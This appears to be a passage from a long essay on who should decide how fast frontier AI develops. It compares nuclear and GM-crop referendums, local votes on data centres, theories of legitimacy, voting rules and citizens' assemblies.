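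After Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power, parliament chose 2010 as the closing date for the country's reactors, although none of the options on the ballot had mentioned that date. The industry finished the reactors under construction, and by 1985 Sweden had twelve, twice as many as on the day of the vote. From 1987 to 2006 the law also forbade anyone to draw up plans for a new reactor in Sweden, a rare case of a limit that covered design work as well as construction.

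Parliament gradually abandoned the phase-out without another referendum. In 1997 it dropped the 2010 deadline, and in 2010 it allowed companies to replace old reactors. Since 2024 companies have also been able to build additional reactors at new sites. Six reactors did close between 1999 and 2020, partly because they had stopped making money.

Governments could act as they chose because the vote was advisory and Lines 1 and 2 set no date. "As fast as jobs and welfare allow" can mean ten years or fifty. A majority vote to slow AI "as far as competition permits" would leave a government just as much discretion.

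### Britain asks everyone, and then asks a sample

Before deciding whether to allow commercial GM crops, the British government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?" in the summer of 2003. Anyone could attend one of about 675 meetings or fill in a questionnaire, and nearly 37,000 people returned the questionnaire. About 86 per cent of them said they would not be happy to eat GM food, 8 per cent said they would, and more than half said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

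The organisers suspected that campaigners would dominate the open meetings, so they recruited 77 people from varied backgrounds who had not been active on the issue. They divided them into ten groups, each of which met twice, two weeks apart. The recruits were much less sure of their views at the start. As they learned more, they worried more about the risks, but they also became readier to accept that GM technology might have benefits, for example in medicine. The board in charge of the debate concluded that there was no silent majority with quite different opinions.

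Tom Horlick-Jones, Nick Pidgeon and colleagues, who evaluated the debate independently, agreed that the public was uneasy and distrusted both the government and the companies, but thought the debate had exaggerated outright opposition. They had a polling company survey 1,363 people shortly afterwards. A little over a third opposed GM food, about one in eight supported it, and the largest group, around four in ten, did neither. The evaluators also criticised the organisers for reaching few people who were not already interested, which was partly due to a tight budget and timetable.

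The two sets of figures can be used to estimate how much self-selection skewed the questionnaire results. Opponents outnumbered supporters by nearly eleven to one in the questionnaires but by less than three to one in the survey, so an opponent was about four times as likely as a supporter to send in a questionnaire. The questions differed, so the estimate is rough, but the gap is large enough to show that 37,000 volunteers can be a worse guide to opinion than 1,363 people chosen to represent the country. An open online consultation on the pace of AI would have the same weakness, even if millions took part.

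The debate was not binding. In March 2004 the government approved one GM maize in principle, subject to conditions. Its developer, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks because the conditions would have made it unprofitable. Britain therefore grew no commercial GM crops, as most questionnaire respondents had wished. The debate was at most one of several causes.

### Data centres on the ballot

Most public votes on AI so far have been about data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided about 40 local measures on them. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Across all the measures, 77 per cent of voters rejected data centre development. CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), counted 41 measures.

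Mahoney writes that voters in the other places either banned construction or halted planned projects. That probably overstates the legal effect of some measures. The tracker Mahoney links to, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes caps on electricity use and bans, but also advisory questions and rules that only require a public vote before a project can go ahead.

Citizens rather than officials had initiated more than half of the ballot measures, so the votes took place largely where opponents were already organised. Like the people who filled in the British questionnaires, these towns were not a representative sample of their country. But every registered voter in the towns could take part, so the results are a fair measure of opinion among the residents who voted.

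Councils had begun to act earlier. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data centre applications for a year. The same month Tucson's council voted 7–0 against bringing the huge Project Blue within the city limits, where it would have used city water. In June 2026 Snohomish County adopted the emergency moratorium that its citizens' assembly had not been asked about.

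### Slower AI, or cheaper electricity

Many people who voted against data centres were thinking about their bills. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. Others object to pollution and water use, or to companies placing the buildings in Black neighbourhoods without asking. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure as only one of voters' concerns, alongside electricity costs, land use and local control.

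A ballot with one question cannot separate these motives, but pollsters could. They could ask opponents whether they would accept the same building if the company supplied its own clean power and lowered local taxes. People who would then agree were objecting to the building's effects on power and taxes. Those who would still refuse might be objecting to AI, and pollsters could check by asking about an identical building that only stored films and photographs.

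How much local votes against data centres slow AI depends on how many other places a developer can try. Suppose each town has a 90 per cent chance of refusing a data centre, independently of the others. A developer with suitable sites in 20 towns still has an 88 per cent chance that at least one town will accept. With sites in only three towns, the chance falls to 27 per cent. Ordinary data centres can go almost anywhere with power and a network connection, so local votes mostly change where they are built. The largest training sites need as much electricity as a city, and far fewer places can supply it, so refusals there could cause real delay.

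After Tucson's council voted against Project Blue, the developer redesigned it to need much less water and pursued it on the same land, just outside the city limits. One Project wants global environmental standards to prevent this kind of undercutting.

Even a real shortage of data centres would not let voters choose what slows down. A company short of computing power could limit use of its chatbot and keep training its next model, so voters who wanted slower development would get slower deployment instead. It is too soon to tell what the November measures will do, since most of the data centres they affect would not have opened for a year or more.

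### What frontier AI has in common with a reactor, and what it lacks

Austria's vote was effective partly because Zwentendorf was a single visible plant that could not start without a law. New nuclear plants face more obstacles today. According to SCNAT's *Checking in with… Jochen Markard*, a Swiss plant would have to pass seven critical points before it could run, from the referendum to the final construction work, and a "no" at one of the key decisions could halt the process. By contrast, training a frontier model in the United States requires no permit. The data centre is visible, but an observer outside cannot tell whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering routine questions.

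A government could give a vote on AI similar force by requiring a licence for large training runs. Voters would then have something specific to refuse, as long as the definition of "large" was updated as training methods improved.

Each national vote was also held in the country that controlled the reactors or the fields. Swiss voters could keep GM crops out of Swiss soil whatever American farmers planted. With frontier AI, a country that slowed its own laboratories would still be exposed to models trained elsewhere, as Austria was to fallout from Chernobyl. Voters in a country with no frontier laboratory could vote on which models to admit, but they would have no training runs to stop.

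A limit on frontier AI could easily have an expiry date, a feature that helped win over cautious voters in Switzerland. The period would have to be much shorter than five or ten years. Nuclear plants take so long to plan and build that a ten-year pause may set nuclear power back by one generation of technology, whereas AI companies can release several generations of models in a year. A six-month limit that lapsed unless voters or an assembly renewed it would keep the choice with the public, and a published test for lifting it would prevent repeated extensions like those of the GM moratorium.

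Like the Swiss pauses, a limit on new frontier models would also take nothing away from voters' daily lives, at least until people in other countries began to use the next model. Banning GM crops was easy when no Swiss farmer grew them. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots and would resist losing them, but no voter depends on a model that nobody has trained yet.

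## Who has the right to decide

Austrian voters could stop a reactor, and Swiss voters a crop, because national law made their votes binding. No law specifies who may decide how fast frontier AI develops. Company boards, presidents, voters and citizens' assemblies could all claim the right, but on different grounds.

### Three reasons to accept a decision you dislike

Suppose somebody orders every AI company to wait six months between frontier models. An engineer who thinks this is a mistake might still accept it because she had a say in the decision, because she thinks whoever made it acted openly and can be held accountable for it, or because the order makes AI safer without imposing too great a burden.

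Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf used input and output legitimacy to analyse the European Union, and *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added throughput for the process between them. The table applies all three to four bodies that might order the wait.

| Who decides | Who took part | How fairly the process ran | How good the result is likely to be |
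|---|---|---|---|
| A company's board | Directors, who answer to shareholders | Private meetings, and outsiders learn only what the company publishes | Close technical knowledge, but a financial interest, and the order binds one company |
| An elected government | Every voter, in an election about many other things | Open debates and courts, but also lobbying | It can bind every company in the country, but often acts slowly |
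| A referendum | Every voter, on this question | Anyone can check the count, but someone chooses the wording | Depends on what voters know |
| An assembly chosen by lottery | A few dozen or a few hundred people | Members hear several sides, but organisers pick the speakers | Well informed, but somebody else has to carry it out |

A referendum does best on participation and a board does worst. The assembly is harder to place, because nearly everyone would take part only in the sense that somebody like them did. An American adult's chance of a seat on a 100-member national council would be about 1 in 2.7 million.

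Schmidt (2019) argues in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* that a fair process is indispensable but cannot make up for missing participation or bad results. A company that published the minutes of every board meeting would be easier to trust, but the public would still have no vote.

Decisions about the pace of AI are hard to justify by their results. If no catastrophe follows a slowdown, supporters will say it worked and opponents will say it was unnecessary. People would therefore have to judge the decision mostly by who took part and how they reached it.

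### Who counts as the public

Democracies usually let only citizens vote. A rival view, the all-affected principle, holds that people should be able to influence the collective decisions that affect them, regardless of borders (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*).

The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote is hard to apply, because who is affected can depend on the result. Suppose Americans vote on whether a laboratory may train a model that could disable power grids anywhere. If they vote yes, the model may affect Kenyans, who should therefore have had a vote, but if they vote no, it won't affect Kenyans, who had no claim to one. The political philosopher Robert Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which for frontier AI means everyone on Earth. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) accepts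 that ideally there would be no limit on who votes, but wants limits on what they may vote about.

A narrower principle gives a vote only to people who must obey the resulting law. Americans could then vote on a law about training AI models in the United States, but Kenyans could not, even though the models would reach Kenya. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude in *Enfranchising all subjected* that this principle has serious difficulties of its own and that the all-affected principle has to supplement it.

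The choice of who votes can reverse the result. In a hypothetical world of 100 adults, five live in the country with the frontier laboratories. Three of those five want slower AI, as do 38 of the other 95. A vote in that country would slow AI by three to two, while a global vote would keep the present pace by 59 to 41. To reverse the global result, each of the five would need more than 19 times as many votes as each person elsewhere. If everyone's vote counted equally, the global vote would keep the present pace even if all five wanted slower AI.

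One could argue that a national majority that wants to slow AI down should get its way even if the rest of the world disagrees, because a country needs nobody's permission to restrain its own companies. If the country wanted to race and the rest of the world did not, it would be imposing a danger on people who had refused it, which is harder to defend. But slowing down also harms people abroad. A country with few doctors might lose more from a delay in medical AI than the country that voted for the delay.

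A global vote would also need China's cooperation. In *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023), Aviv Ovadya is fairly hopeful about this because parts of China have held their own deliberations and Chinese citizens took part in a pilot of the global climate assembly. Ovadya thinks the Chinese government might accept more such exercises if it controlled how the proceedings and results were broadcast in China. Chinese citizens would then have a say, but they might not hear all the views of other participants.

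### People who are not yet born

The all-affected principle covers future people too, and they may greatly outnumber the living. They can't vote, so someone must represent them. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, who can advise public bodies but not overrule them. An assembly on AI could reserve some seats for members whose only job is to argue for people born after 2050.

Members representing future people would have to guess what those people would want. They could argue for caution, because extinction would prevent future people from existing, or for speed, because a cure found ten years earlier would help everyone born afterwards. Jones's economic model supported either position, depending on whether AI improved health.

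Anyone speaking for future generations could more confidently ask for decisions that those generations can reverse. People born in 2050 could speed up AI that their parents had slowed, though they could not recover the lives lost because of the delay. Nobody could reverse a catastrophe that killed everyone. This is a reason to give extra weight to irreversible risks, but it does not favour every slowdown, because a delay might also do irreversible harm if it let a dictatorship take permanent control of the most powerful AI.

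### What the companies know, and what they want

AI companies have a serious case for setting the pace themselves, because they see a model's behaviour months before anyone else and can act on it the same day. Anthropic, for example, put off a training run without waiting for a law. *Democratic AI is Possible*, which supports public control, agrees that developers are closer to the information a good decision requires and can decide faster than governments can regulate. It argues that companies should therefore build democratic processes into their own decisions, so that legitimacy does not depend on how quickly governments act.

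Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, responded to Amodei's September essay five days later in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei is probably sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf wrote that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". He thinks each of the proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise any that got in its way.

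Karpf also asks who would pay the embedded evaluators. By Karpf's account, Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator doing similar work for $80,000 would eventually apply for one of those jobs. If the evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money would probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

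A government could deal with much of this by taxing the companies to pay evaluators well and barring evaluators from working for a laboratory for two years after they leave. A proposal that benefits Anthropic can also benefit everyone else.

Karpf's more lasting point is that an interested party should not have the final word. The companies' knowledge and speed are good reasons to let them stop without asking anyone, but not to let them decide alone when it is safe to restart. By then there is time to consult others, and outsiders could have seen the evidence too.

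### Whether the public knows enough

The most common argument against letting Americans decide the pace of AI is that most of them say they know little about it. In *Democratizing AI Governance*, Ter-Minassian (2025) sets out the case for experts before recommending a mixture of expert and public control. The case is that scientists establish facts by testing, not by voting, and that popular accounts make people both too frightened of AI and too hopeful about it. Ter-Minassian's example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when epidemiologists' advice on lockdowns took precedence over public opinion.

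The pandemic supports letting experts decide less than it seems to. Epidemiologists could estimate how many deaths a lockdown would prevent, but their training did not qualify them to decide how many months of school those lives were worth. Likewise, experts can estimate *r*, the risk of AI's present pace, but have no special authority over *t*, the risk people should tolerate.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain why expertise can't settle questions of value. If somebody could prove which values were correct, the proof would justify imposing them on everyone. Nobody can, and reasonable people disagree even about whether correct values exist. This leaves a "justificatory gap", which supporters of democratic alignment hope to fill by giving everyone affected a say. Steingrüber and Baum are writing about how AI should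 behave, and they doubt that a chatbot's values coerce its users. The argument for giving people a say is stronger for the pace of AI, because someone who dislikes a chatbot's values can switch to another or use none, but nobody can opt out of living in a world with frontier AI.

Large groups can sometimes beat experts on questions of fact as well. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter has a 55 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 per cent of the time. A majority of 11 experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time is right in about 99 per cent of cases, and it takes about 500 of the 55 per cent voters to match them.

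The theorem also works in reverse, so if each voter has only a 45 per cent chance of being right, a majority vote among 1,001 people is almost certain to be wrong. The assumption that voters judge independently also fails if thousands of them have seen the same misleading advertisement or asked the same chatbot. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts can use the theorem by voting among themselves, and that it assumes a correct answer exists. There is a correct answer to how large a risk is, but there may not be one to how much risk to accept.

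### Governments that people have already elected

Giving the public a special vote on AI may also be unnecessary, because it already elects governments. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes this duplication of existing institutions one of five objections to wider participation. The other four are that it meets no real demand for legitimacy, uses up resources in a way that leads to injustice, creates moral problems that the public overlooks, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices its supporters complain about. Himmelreich would instead make the agencies that carry out decisions more democratic.

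The objection that citizens' panels would duplicate the work of agencies is a good one where an agency already has authority. If a drug regulator is checking an AI system that diagnoses cancer, a panel on the same system might add little except delay. But developers in the US don't need an agency's approval for a training run, so a panel on the pace of development would not duplicate an existing review.

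If Congress created such an agency, Himmelreich's approach would suit it well. The agency could publish its tests, hold hearings, and explain in writing why it had chosen a 90-day wait over a 60-day one. Companies and citizens could then challenge its reasons in court. This would help people who can't spare three weekends for an assembly.

Participation does take time, and not everyone can spare it. The Snohomish County assembly paid its members about $12.50 an hour, less than Washington's minimum wage. But Himmelreich argues against a very broad proposal, in which more people are more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. A vote on pace would involve many people in a single decision, so it would take far less of their time. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, note that people still disagree about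 what "democratizing AI" means, and describe eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions that look plausible.

### Patients who cannot wait

A majority that slows AI may harm people who need it quickly. Suppose 20 of 1,000 voters have a disease that faster AI might help to cure in time. The other 980 could outvote them and lose little from the delay.

In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss whether people with more at stake should have more votes. One rule they consider gives each person votes in proportion to how much the decision affects her. Suppose a slowdown would raise each patient's chance of dying by 50 percentage points, while the faster pace exposes everyone to a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a catastrophe. Each patient then has roughly 500 times as much at stake as a healthy voter, so the 20 patients would cast 10,000 votes and overrule everyone else. If the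 chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10, each patient would have only five votes, and the healthy voters would usually decide. Whoever estimated the risk to set the weights would therefore largely determine the result before anyone voted.

Another rule, from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, avoids this by giving everyone the same total voting power, which they can divide among many decisions as they like. Patients could use most of theirs on AI, but so could anyone else with a strong interest in speed, including the companies' shareholders.

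A simpler protection is to limit what the majority may decide. *Democratic AI is Possible* suggests handing a decision to a democratic process when it affects third parties, they can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense of the process. Training a frontier model meets all three conditions. A hospital's use of an existing model to read consenting patients' scans mostly fails the first two, so a vote on pace need not cover it.

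Patients whose cure depends on the next frontier model have a conflict with the majority that no exemption can remove. The majority should at least pay for other research into these patients' diseases during the delay.

Minorities who fear AI are in a similar position when the majority wants speed. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, warns against a kind of democracy whose supporters decide which values are good, assume that most people share them, and then pressure everyone else to conform. Campaigners on either side of the debate over pace could do the same, especially if they treated a 60 per cent poll result as what "the people" want.

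### Assemblies that go home

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, thinks the discussion has concentrated too much on polite conversation among strangers. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, he complains that OpenAI's call for public input covered questions AI companies find troublesome but avoided those central to their profits, such as who decides on releasing new versions.

Farrell and others who share this criticism put more faith in lasting publics, such as unions, churches, parties and patients' groups, which people join because they care about the result. These groups bargain with each other year after year, so those that lose accept the result in the hope of winning later. They also stay around to defend what they have won. The members of an assembly meet for a few weekends and leave no organisation behind, which may be partly why French ministers could weaken so many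 of the climate convention's proposals.

The rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States show that members of the public can help settle a technical question when they stay involved. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate over a new allocation algorithm, but had to let patients and donors' families take part. The groups disagreed about what was fair but kept meeting, and after ten years they settled on a formula that most of them could accept.

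Frontier AI will keep changing if its public takes ten years to form. *Solidarity, Not Speed, for AI Governance* (Poggiali, 2025) defends slowness as a way to give democracies time to consult people. This is slightly circular when the consultation is about pace, because the public would need slower AI to have time to decide whether it wants slower AI. One solution would be a short pause with a fixed end, but somebody would have to order it before the public was consulted.

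Deliberative democrats reply that organised groups leave many people out. Patients have charities and companies have lobbyists, but few organisations speak for a teenager whose future job may disappear. Ovadya argues that people chosen by lottery are a far more representative group than people chosen by election, and that they have time to learn, whereas busy voters may go by gut instinct. Assemblies also don't have to be one-off events. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, a small deliberative body chooses the questions and larger ones answer them.

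The two sides' views are partly compatible. A permanent assembly could work out what a cross-section of the public thinks about the pace of AI. Unions and patients' groups could give evidence to it and then campaign for or against its verdict, which would provide the political force that assemblies lack.

### Six levels of control

*Democratic AI is Possible* defines six Democracy Levels, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars, to distinguish a real transfer of power from a public relations exercise. Each level describes how far an authority, such as a company or a government, has handed a certain kind of decision to a democratic process. The right-hand column applies the levels to a company deciding how long to wait before training its next model.

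| Level | What the public process does | How the wait would come about |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company chooses |
| L1 | Informs the authority, when asked | An assembly suggests six months, and the company makes of this what it likes |
| L2 | Writes a full decision, which stands unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules set beforehand | The assembly's six-month rule takes effect unless the company can show, say, that it is unworkable |
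| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must wait six months if it is legally and technically able to |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically | A new assembly meets whenever a model passes a set threshold |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | Democratic bodies choose the threshold and the type of assembly, and check each other |

A higher level is not always better, because an ill-informed or manipulated assembly does more harm if its decision is binding. The framework therefore also covers the quality of the process, the authority's ability to bind itself, and public trust. To judge quality, an evaluator would ask whether participants were representative and informed, had time to deliberate, and produced something usable. The process should also withstand manipulation and be open to outside checks.

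The amount of power a decision-making body has does not always match the quality of its process. The framework's designers rate Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether individual social media posts stay up, at L4 for those rulings but only L1 for its advice on policy. Meta did not design the board to represent the public.

The French climate convention had nearly the opposite profile. Organisers balanced its 150 members on six characteristics, including age, education and type of home town, and experts and lawyers helped them write usable proposals. But it was more exposed to pressure. According to Ter-Minassian, some members felt that experts were steering them, activists lobbied them near the venue, and they had little time to consider the more than 1,000 suggestions the public sent in online. In practice the convention was at L1, although Macron's promise to pass on the results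 "without a filter" sounded like L2 or even L3. The government set no rules in advance for rejecting or changing a proposal, and then did both as it saw fit.

Landemore's plan for a worldwide consultation would also be L1, because nobody would have to follow the result. Its quality would vary between tiers, since the quick chatbot consultation would be less representative and harder to check than the later assemblies. The authorities have not committed to anything yet. Landemore appeals by name to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to take part, and asks governments to promise to act on the results.

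Anthropic could raise part of the plan to L2 by agreeing to add the public's draft to Claude's constitution unless the draft failed tests published beforehand. Landemore asks the company to open the next revision to the public, because a small internal team wrote the January 2026 version with a few outside experts. But Anthropic's decisions about when to train its next model would stay at L0.

The levels are also limited as a guide to pace because they describe one authority handing over its own power, while the pace of frontier AI depends on several companies and at least two governments. If one laboratory reached L5 but its rivals stayed at L0, it could have almost no effect on the frontier.

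### When an elected president says no

Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, when polls showed that most voters thought AI was moving too fast. Suppose that 500 Americans chosen by lottery met for three weekends, heard the case against slowing down from Trump's own advisers, and still voted three to one to recommend a six-month wait between frontier models. Their recommendation would have no legal force, because they would hold no public office, unlike the president, whom voters elected.

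Winning an election gives a president the authority to decide, but it does not show that voters agree with each decision. If 52 voters out of 100 elect a president and 70 of the same 100 want slower AI, at least 22 of the president's voters want slower AI and chose the president for other reasons. Trump's 2024 election also came before AI agents had attacked anyone or chief executives had asked for a slowdown.

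Trump could answer that leaders should sometimes resist public opinion, particularly about a rival power, and that voters can judge the results later. This is a respectable view of representation, but it is weaker than usual here because Trump can't run for president again. Voters could punish only his party, and only after companies had released several more generations of models.

The assembly's verdict would still be more useful than another poll. A president can dismiss a poll by saying that people don't understand the subject or haven't thought about China. That is much harder to say of people who have spent three weekends studying both. Unlike a poll finding that AI is moving "too fast", the verdict would also include a number that Congress could put into a bill.

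Macron's public promise did not protect the proposals of France's climate convention, and Trump has made no such promise, so there is little reason to expect a president to yield to the public.

Other institutions could act on the verdict without the president. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, lets citizens put a proposed law to a statewide vote by collecting signatures. An assembly could draft the law, and the vote would let far more people take part than an assembly of 500 can. Ireland did something similar in 2018, when voters legalised abortion after a citizens' assembly had recommended it, although parliament had to agree to the referendum. A Californian law would bind only companies within the state's jurisdiction, and Congress could override it.

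Congress could also give assemblies some force in advance by passing a law that requires both chambers to vote on an assembly's recommendation within 60 days. The president could still veto the resulting bill, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. But every member would have to vote for or against a specific limit, and voters would know whom to hold responsible.
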